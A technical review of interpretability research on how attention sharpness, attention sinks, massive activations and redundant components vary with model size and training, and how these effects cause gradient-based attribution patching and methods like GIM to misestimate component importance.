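*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) measures keys in 16 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In 99.8% of the 5,888 heads, the largest squared key length was at most 5 times the average, so heads in this size range rarely have one or two keys that are much longer than the rest. A head can still focus sharply without such a key if its query aligns well with one token. The paper warns that models with 70 billion parameters or more may behave differently.

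Differences in training recipe can easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 270-million-parameter models in two styles, one based on GPT and the other on Llama. Early in training, entropy in the upper layers was 0.621 in the GPT-style model and 0.723 in the Llama-style one. Most of the difference came from the MLP. When they gave the GPT-style model a gated MLP, in which two signals are multiplied together, its entropy rose to 0.708. Someone comparing a small, recent model with a large, older one could therefore mistake a change in MLP design for an effect of scale.

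Context length causes a similar problem. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) measured four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters while they answered questions. Gemma-3-1B had the highest average entropy, 2.40, compared with 1.90 for a small DeepSeek model. But Gemma's answers averaged 133 tokens and DeepSeek's only 26, so Gemma had more tokens to spread its attention over. Dividing each entropy by its maximum halfway through an average answer gives about 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for DeepSeek, so on this rough calculation Gemma's attention is no less focused.

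An average over heads can also hide the heads that matter. If 95 of a model's 100 heads have an entropy of 4 and the other five have an entropy of zero, the average is 3.8. A model whose 100 heads all have an entropy of 3.8 has the same average but no fully focused heads. If the task under study depends on those five heads, gradient estimates could fail for the first model and work for the second. A head can also have low entropy because it focuses on an attention sink, a token that carries little information.

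### Sharpening during training

The evidence that attention sharpens during training is more direct, because researchers can compare saved copies of the same model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for OLMo 1B in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* and found that its attention entropy fell steeply early in training and slowly after that.

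Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow part. Once a head has learned which tokens to attend to, it can still improve by making the gaps between their scores larger. Let $b$ be the standard deviation of its scores. Most choices are soon settled, so the remaining error comes from close contests between the top two tokens. Larger gaps settle more of these contests, and the error falls in proportion to $1/b$. The slope of $1/b$ is proportional to $1/b^2$, so the push to sharpen gets weaker as the head gets sharper:

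$$\frac{db}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{b^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \propto \tau^{1/3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps so far. Increasing $\tau$ tenfold makes the scores about 2.2 times as spread out. The growth slows but continues as long as the head's ideal attention is much sharper than its current attention.

In Pythia-12B, the score spreads of the focused heads followed this pattern fairly well late in training, while those of the less focused heads grew more slowly or levelled off. Liu and colleagues saw similar growth in example heads from the two smaller Pythia models. They judged the match by drawing a line with a slope of one third alongside the curves. They did not fit the exponent for attention scores, so the exact rate is uncertain.

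*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026), another study of saved checkpoints, suggests that the geometry of queries and keys changes with entropy. It measured how many independent directions the matrix of attention scores uses. In GPT-2 small, heads used more directions when their entropy was higher, with a correlation of 0.55. A chain of correlations from the keys to entropy held in only four of the six model series, all of them with 410 million parameters or fewer.

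If larger models also train for longer, they could have sharper attention for that reason alone. Training every model for the same number of steps isn't enough to isolate the effect of size. The Pythia models, for example, have different peak learning rates at different sizes, so they reach different values of $\tau$ after the same number of steps. One would have to compare them at the same $\tau$, or at least show that the difference in $\tau$ was too small to explain the result.

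### Longer texts spread attention out

Newer models often work with much longer texts, which tends to make attention less sharp. As the table at the start of this section shows, a score gap of 10 gives one token 96% of the attention among 1,000 keys but only 18% among 100,000. The same total weight is divided among more tokens, so a head has to widen its score gaps to stay equally focused.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this kind of spreading while five open models worked through long chains of reasoning. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and included Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Attention entropy rose by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per reasoning step in all five. Over 50 steps, that is like spreading attention evenly over two to three times as many tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise is a matter of definition, because the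 maximum entropy rises with the length of the text. The narrow range suggests that the rate of spreading varies little between these models, but the measurements don't show whether the larger ones started out sharper.

Some developers counteract the spreading directly. The model that Qu and colleagues built on multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of keys. This matches the formula for $\Delta$, in which the gap a head needs also grows with $\log N$.

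More diffuse attention doesn't necessarily make gradients more reliable, since the softmax is also flat near a weight of zero.

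## Do larger models send more attention to one token and compress their activations?

Larger Llama 3.1 models put more attention on the first token, but most other model families that researchers have compared show no clear trend. The first token carries little information, so many of the attention heads that focus on it are idle. Activations also become compressed in the middle layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, but the main study of this effect doesn't establish that it gets stronger with size.

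### Why heads use attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. This token is called the attention sink. If its value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. In the paper's example, the beginning marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

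They argue that idle heads are useful because every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected the other tokens much more without the beginning marker. Their bound on how much such a change can spread depends on the number of layers and heads and on the length of the text, so they predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

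In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether heads need a way to do nothing. They trained models of about 60 million parameters with an extra key in every head and fixed its value vector at zero, so attention to it contributed nothing. About 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink and none used the first token, compared with 18% using the first token in the ordinary model. The two models performed about equally well. In a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1 reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to about 2% and raised the loss only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

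### Where massive activations come from

The first token usually also has a few very large values in its residual stream, which researchers call massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks, mainly MLPs, add values often several orders of magnitude larger than normal. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them out. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so a token's position matters far more than which token it is.

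These large numbers produce an attention sink through normalization, the rescaling before each attention or MLP update. When a few entries in a vector are very large, rescaling pushes the rest close to zero. The first token therefore has nearly the same normalized vector, and nearly the same key, in every prompt. If a head's queries tend to point towards that key, the head will attend to the first token by default.

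However, sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard version, 46.0% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. When they replaced normalization with a bounded function that acts on each number separately, the largest activation fell to 153, but the share of heads with a sink rose to 61.0%.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a different mechanism, which combines the constants the model adds to its queries with the way the first MLP and the keys process a token's position. Setting those constants to zero reduced the average attention on the first token from 0.56 to 0.25. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced it to 0.02. Other models lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks, so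 we shouldn't expect sinks in different model families to respond to size in the same way.

### Sinks in models of different sizes

The clearest evidence for an effect of size comes from the Llama 3.1 family. Barbero and colleagues used a metric from Gu and colleagues that counts the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_{i1}^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

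Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, and $s_{i1}$ the attention weight that position $i$ gives to the first token. The bracketed term counts as 1 if the average is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8 and 170 prompts, they got these results (the last column is calculated from the others):

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold |
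|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% | about 3,500 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises by 32 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, with most of the increase between 8B and 70B. But the largest model also has more than six times as many heads without a strong sink, so it has many more active heads to interpret despite its higher proportion of idle ones.

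The paper's introduction says that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the first token, but the sink rate in the table, 78.29%, is a share of heads. If 78.29% of heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token, the average attention on that token across all heads could be from 63% to 96%. For the 8B model, the same calculation gives 37% to 89%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the sink rates alone how much the average attention on the first token increased.

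Comparing models from one family removes many differences in data and training methods. Sun and colleagues found that the length of the query and key vectors was the most important architectural factor, with the share of sink heads rising from 4.1% to 46.0% as they increased the length from 8 to 128. All three Llama models use a length of 128, so this factor can't explain differences between them. But the number of layers, the number of heads and the width all increase together, so comparing three models isn't enough to tell which of these matters. Each model also comes from a single training run.

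Having only one run per size could be important. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same very small model with three random seeds, and the average attention on the first token was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. Large models might vary much less, but we can't check that without more runs.

Gu and colleagues compared five model families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT) and found that larger models tended to have more obvious attention sinks only in Pythia, where even the 14-million-parameter model had them. In Llama 2, the sink rate was 92.47% at 7B and 91.69% at 13B.

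These results don't necessarily conflict with those for Llama 3.1, because Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, Llama 3 8B already had a sink rate of 99.02%, which leaves almost no room for larger models to score higher. Perhaps nearly every head uses the first token to some extent, and larger models have more heads that attend to almost nothing else. Gu and colleagues also found that the sink rate tends to fall as prompts get longer, especially at stricter thresholds, so the Llama 3.1 percentages may not apply to prompts of other lengths.

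The metric also covers only the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some models, and training after pretraining can strengthen them.

### Training and design can matter as much as size

Several training choices change the sink rate, the share of heads with a sink, by as much as it differs between the Llama models. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data for their 7-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. When they varied only the learning rate, it ranged from 18.6% to 51.5%. In general, better-trained models had more sinks.

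Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and much more common when they were longer. In another experiment, always putting the beginning marker first during training raised the sink rate from 65% to 91% (with the 0.3 threshold). When the marker was left out of the input to a model trained this way, the sinks disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Anyone who leaves the marker out of a prompt before computing gradients may therefore be studying a model that no longer works properly.

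Some newer designs use gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a gate that can shrink it, so a head can contribute little without relying on a sink. Sun and colleagues found that gates computed from the current token's vector eliminated sinks and massive activations with little effect on performance, as long as each head had its own gate. Strong sinks remained when the gates depended only on the token's position or identity.

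In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, each head instead has a learned extra term in its softmax that can absorb attention. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, still found first-token sinks in the models' middle layers. They suggest the sinks remain because the extra term has no value vector, so the model can't use it to store a constant output. That can't be the whole explanation, since the extra key that Gu and colleagues added had a value of zero and still replaced the first-token sink. One difference between the methods is that an extra key's score depends on the query, whereas the GPT-OSS term is the same for every query in a head.

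### What a sink does to gradients

A head that attends almost entirely to a sink is saturated but contributes almost nothing, so an estimate near zero is correct unless the patch would activate the head. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is active only when the prompt contains an apostrophe. Such prompt-dependent heads may be common, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of sinks in middle and late layers depends on the prompt.

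The $\log(1/\alpha)$ rule from *Whose Effect Is It?* shows how large a change it takes to switch a head on. In its exact form, a token has attention weight $\alpha$ and $L = \log(1/\alpha)$. If its score rises by $\delta$ while the other scores stay fixed, then for any positive $t$:

$$\delta \le L - t \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_{\text{new}} \le \sigma\big(-t - \log(1-\alpha)\big), \qquad \delta \ge L + t \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_{\text{new}} \ge \sigma(t)$$

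Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. For a token with a weight of 0.001, $L$ is 6.9. With $t = 2$, a rise of up to 4.9 leaves the weight at 0.12 or less, while a rise of at least 8.9 takes it to 0.88 or more, so the head goes from mostly off to mostly on within a range of about 4. The gradient at the starting point doesn't show this change. A linear estimate from it gives an increase in weight of less than 0.01 for a rise of either 4.9 or 8.9.

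The gradient is accurate in the opposite direction. If the head starts active, with a weight of 0.89 on the token, a patch that lowers the score by 9 reduces the weight by 0.89, and the gradient predicts a reduction of 0.88. In this example, the sink makes the head hard to detect only when the gradient is computed on the prompt where the head is idle.

Stronger sinks make heads harder to switch on. In a 1,000-token prompt where the sink gets 80% of the attention and the other tokens share the rest equally, each other token's $L$ is 8.5. If the sink gets 99%, $L$ is 11.5. As with sharper attention in general, this should mean fewer false negatives unless patches also change scores more in larger models. The Llama 3.1 sink rates don't measure whether they do. The formula also covers only a change to one key, but a new query can switch a head on by lowering the sink's score.

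Sinks affect the scores of the first token too. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured gradients of the training loss in models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the values, because the gradient for the value of token $s$ is a weighted sum over all the positions that attend to it:

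$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$. A sink has a large weight in every term. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating can reduce this concentration in a version of Pythia-410M.

These are gradients of the loss over whole batches of text, not attribution scores for one prediction. But if the same pattern holds for attribution, ranking tokens by gradient norm could put the beginning marker at the top. The result would also depend on where in the network the researcher takes the gradient. Chen and colleagues measured it just after normalization. Going back through normalization shrinks a gradient roughly in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so the massive activations at the first token cancel much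 of its excess gradient.

Massive activations can also cause saturation. Suppose a vector has one entry of 1,000 and other entries with a combined length of 1. After normalization, the large entry makes up almost the whole vector. Setting it to zero would remove it completely, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only about one part in a million. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly removed what the first MLP in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, and the sink rate in the affected layers fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. A gradient estimate could easily miss an effect like this.

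This problem mostly affects methods that compare the first token's activations with zero or delete part of them. It doesn't affect attribution patching when both prompts begin with the same token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in the two prompts, and attribution patching correctly estimates its effect as exactly zero.

### Compression in the middle layers

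Activation entropy measures how evenly a layer's activations are spread over different directions. It is separate from attention entropy, which describes the weights of one query. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the vectors for all $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$, one row per token, and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, which show how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix-based entropy is

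$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

It is zero if all the vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum if they are spread equally over all available directions.

In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, this entropy dropped sharply at the layers where massive activations appeared, stayed low through the middle of the network, and rose again near the end. Layer-to-layer changes in the first token's size correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 on average. The correlation with the sink rate was weaker, at 0.58.

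Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that massive activations cause this drop. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the largest direction accounts for at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length, regardless of the other tokens' directions. As $c$ grows, this share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

The result also shows that low entropy can be misleading, because a layer can look almost completely compressed while nearly all its tokens remain as varied as possible. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular to each other, and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The entropy is about 0.015, out of a possible 6.9. Without the first token, the entropy of the other 999 is 6.9, which is also the maximum for that many tokens.

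Real activations are less extreme, but one token still causes much of the compression. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. Some models kept their sinks without the compression, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks don't require massive activations.

Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern of compression, but these larger models were tested on only one maths problem. That is enough to show that compression occurs in large models, but not whether it gets stronger with size. In Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, compression emerged at about the same point in training, around step 1,000.

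None of these studies of compression compared gradient estimates with real patching, so they don't connect low activation entropy to gradient error. Low entropy wouldn't cause errors by itself, because the gradients of a linear network would predict every patch exactly, however compressed its activations were. Compression might help if it made the activations from two prompts more alike, since a gradient is usually more accurate over a shorter distance. A useful test would compare the error of attribution patching with activation entropy in each layer, leaving the first token out of the entropy calculation.

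## Does redundancy grow with size, and what does it hide from gradients?

When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. This happens in models with about 120 million to 7 billion parameters, but the main studies don't establish that it gets stronger with size. Redundancy can cause gradient methods to miss components in a model of any size, because two components that do the same job can both score near zero. This can happen without sharply focused attention, and real patching can miss the same components too.

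### Measuring self-repair

Redundant components may all be active at once, or one may act only when another fails. Self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for a missing component, usually indicates redundancy, but it can also be a side effect of how the model rescales its activations.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two numbers. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring any influence on later components. The other number is the actual change in that logit when they remove the component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

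$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

### Removing layers and heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts and averaged the results over 15 replacements. For most prompts and layers, removal had less impact than the layer's direct effect, although it should have at least that much because later layers may also depend on the removed one.

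In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Other attention layers hardly changed, but several later MLP layers lowered the answer's logit less than before. On average, the compensation was only partial. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts, so dropout did not cause the compensation.

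Removing an entire layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model. They examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes.

How much the model compensated for a removed head varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a large direct effect on many tokens, but this had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head.

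Part of the compensation came from the final normalization, which enlarges everything that remains when the loss of a head makes the residual stream shorter. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and consider it only a rough guide.

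Some MLP neurons also partly cancel what earlier heads add. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but the neuron differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

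Gradients can handle some of these cases correctly. If the neuron's response is linear, the gradient includes both the $x$ and the $-0.7x$, so it gives the same total effect as patching. Backup heads are harder because a head that acts only when another one fails may not respond to a very small change.

### Does self-repair get stronger with size?

Redundancy might grow with size because a deeper model has more later heads that could compensate when an early head fails. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer improves. On this view, if an early head doesn't make its improvement, the draft still lacks it and a later head can make it instead.

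The evidence for this idea is mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda added three times a head's output to that head's input. The head's direct effect then fell, as expected if a head contributes less when its output is already present in its input. But they also report anecdotally that heads with some basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be self-repaired.

Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda showed whether redundancy grows with model size. McGrath and colleagues tested one model. Rushing and Nanda tested several, but found self-repair so noisy that it was hard to summarize as a fraction of a head's effect. A comparison across sizes would need such a fraction, measured on the same text in models from one family.

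Edin and colleagues counted cases of one kind of self-repair within attention and found an average of 65 to 1,200 per prompt, depending on the model and dataset. These counts can't show a trend with model size either, because they cover only the top 1% of attention weights, which includes more weights when the prompt is longer or the model has more heads. Prompt length alone could make a large difference, since average length ranged from 78 to 1,184 tokens across the datasets.

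### How similar values hide attention scores

Edin and colleagues studied a kind of self-repair that happens within a single softmax when several tokens carry the same information, so it needs no backup head. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, and the model's output $m$ equals the head's output. Then $m = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$.

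Its slope with respect to each attention weight, $g_k$, is simply the token's value. Putting these slopes into the earlier formula for the gradient of an attention score gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_1} = s_1\big[s_2(g_1 - g_2) + s_3(g_1 - g_3)\big] = 0.5\,\big[0.5(1-1) + 0(1-0)\big] = 0$$

The same calculation gives a gradient of zero for the second score, and the gradient for the third is zero because its weight is zero. The first two gradients are zero even though their weights are at the steepest point of the softmax curve. Raising the first score increases the first weight and reduces the second by the same amount, and since both tokens contribute the same value, the output doesn't change.

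A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so this example uses weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 instead. The gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is then about 0.0005. The table compares the gradient's predictions with the true effects of changing scores by 10.

| Change | True effect on output | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first score | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Lower both scores | −0.96 | −0.01 |
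| Starting with both lowered, restore the first | +0.95 | +0.21 |

Lowering either score alone barely changes the output, but lowering both removes almost all of it. The gradient also misses this joint effect, because its prediction for two changes is the sum of its predictions for each.

The problem is still saturation, but of the two tokens as a group. Together they have 99.9% of the attention, so their combined weight is on the flat part of the curve. If they had only 80%, with 0.4 each, the gradient of each score would be 0.08. A head could also spread nearly all its attention evenly over 100 tokens with the same value. Its entropy would be about 4.6, but the gradients of those tokens' scores would still be close to zero, so attention entropy can't reveal this problem.

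The query-key fix from Kramár and colleagues recomputes the softmax exactly, but this solves only part of the problem. For a patch to the first key, the fix gives an effect of −0.001, which is correct but makes the key look unimportant. If a new query lowers both scores at once, the fix recomputes both weights and captures the large effect.

To check that this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for important heads with at least two attention weights above 0.01 whose slopes $g_k$ were nearly equal. They then removed the two largest attention scores, separately and then together. Removing both had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. They found such cases in every prompt, in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. This confirms the mechanism, but they selected cases where their theory predicted it, so we can't infer from this result what share of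 a model's important heads it affects.

### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues proposed a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which leaves the model's forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, meaning that it divides the scores by 2 before calculating the gradient.
2. It treats the normalization factor as a constant, so the gradient no longer includes the way rescaling makes up for a missing component.
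3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, such as queries and keys.

The higher temperature makes the attention weights more equal. In the example, they change from 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 to about 0.489, 0.489 and 0.022. The third token now has enough weight for its different value to matter, and the gradient with respect to the first score rises from 0.0005 to about 0.011 (leaving out a constant factor for the temperature). The larger gradient credits both scores for their joint effect, but it greatly exaggerates the effect of changing either one alone.

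The halving corrects double counting. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 with a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12 and the key is 15, so setting the input to zero changes their product by 180. The gradient estimate counts 180 for the path through the query and another 180 for the path through the key, for a total of 360, and halving it gives the right answer. But if a component affects only the query, the ordinary estimate is already right and halving makes it too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is coarse for this reason.

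They tested each change by scoring input tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the model's output as they replace the highest-scoring tokens with blanks, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when they replace the lowest-scoring tokens first, so lower is better. These are averages calculated from their results for six datasets and five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters:

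| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Higher temperature alone | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without constant normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the halving with constant normalization. The higher temperature, the only change aimed at self-repair within attention, adds little to the other two and doesn't help by itself. So GIM's success is not good evidence that redundant attention scores are the main source of gradient error, at least for input tokens. Edin and colleagues expect the improvements to carry over to internal components but didn't test the three changes separately there.

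The results by model size don't suggest a growing problem either. Averaged over the six datasets, comprehensiveness was:

| Model | Ordinary gradient | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GIM's advantage over the ordinary gradient is smaller in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. One might expect the opposite if interactions hid more from gradients in larger models. This evidence is weak, because the highest achievable comprehensiveness may differ between models, and each family has only two or three sizes.

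### Why GIM does worse on single heads

Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank the connections between components on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose main score averages the faithfulness ratio $\text{Faith}(k)$ over circuits of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average, well above the 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On the John and Mary task, it beat ordinary attribution patching in all four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, though actually patching each connection did slightly better than GIM in GPT-2.

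A score above 1 means that the reduced circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model did, which can happen if they leave out components that work against that answer. The benchmark's second score measures how closely the circuits match the full model. GIM's average error on this score was 0.07, only slightly lower than the 0.08 for ordinary attribution patching. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main advantage may be in telling helpful components from harmful ones. They consider the second score flawed because it penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components.

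Zhang and Wang got a very different result when they tested GIM on single attention heads. They patched each head separately, took the five with the largest true effects, and measured how far each method's estimates were from those effects. GIM had a larger error than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
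| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 89.5% |

The benchmark and the single-head test favour different scores when components are redundant. Suppose heads A and B can each produce the whole behaviour alone, while head C contributes a tenth of it. Patching one head at a time gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 0.1. A method that reproduces these scores gets a perfect result on the single-head test, but a circuit built from this ranking would start with C and leave out both A and B, losing most of the behaviour. GIM is meant to give A and B high scores, which can improve its circuits even though the single-head test counts those scores as errors.

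Redundancy probably isn't the whole explanation. Halving shrinks many estimates, which could increase the measured error even if the ranking were right, but the ranking also got worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on facts, ordinary attribution patching found 46% of the five most important heads, and GIM found 24%. Zhang and Wang describe only the softmax change in their implementation of GIM, so it is unclear whether they tested all three changes.

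But they also report that GIM reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% in a separate comparison on 20 prompts. This measure wasn't limited to the five most important heads, so GIM may improve estimates for typical heads while making estimates of the largest effects less accurate.

Edin and colleagues say that what a gradient method should estimate depends on the question. If an upstream change would affect several redundant attention scores at once, the method should estimate their joint effect. If it would affect only one, the method should estimate the effect of that score alone. GIM always assumes that all the redundant scores change, an assumption they call naive.

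### Redundancy in four-layer models

In some models, gradients give redundant components high scores. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Donald Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The training lists had 3 to 7 numbers, and the test lists 8 to 11. Ye ranked the 20 heads and MLPs by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and compared this ranking with the drop in accuracy when each was removed.

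For reversing lists, the average rank correlation was 0.72, so the two rankings mostly agreed. For sorting it was only 0.27, and in one of the ten trained models it was −0.18. Early heads tended to have large gradients but little effect when Ye removed them individually, while late heads tended to have small gradients and larger effects.

However, removing the overrated components together in the sorting models reduced accuracy by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points for removing one at a time. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single removals predict, but the group's loss should be compared with the sum of the separate losses, not with the loss from one component. Ye counted 35 overrated heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed about that many from each model, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points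 and the ratio would be closer to 4, which is still much more damage than the single removals predict.

Ye concludes that gradients overrate these components. For sorting, one could equally conclude that removing components one at a time underrates them, since the model needed the group and its components had large gradients. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about attribution patching in large language models, because the size of a weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, not what would happen if its activation changed. Ye also left out the query and key weights, so the experiment doesn't test the gradients of attention scores.

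### When patching is wrong too

Patching one component at a time can miss redundant components too, so even when a study finds that gradients and patching agree well in a large model, they may both miss the same components.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than it sounds. It is usually incomplete, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose a good part of its measured effect and still rank near the top. The risk of missing a component is greater if it is borderline or if self-repair on the task is nearly complete.

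Patching in the opposite direction can help when either component is sufficient alone. With the two equal tokens, for example, restoring one score had a large effect. The gradient was also more informative from that starting point, although it still greatly underestimated the effect. But this approach would miss components that are useful only in combination.

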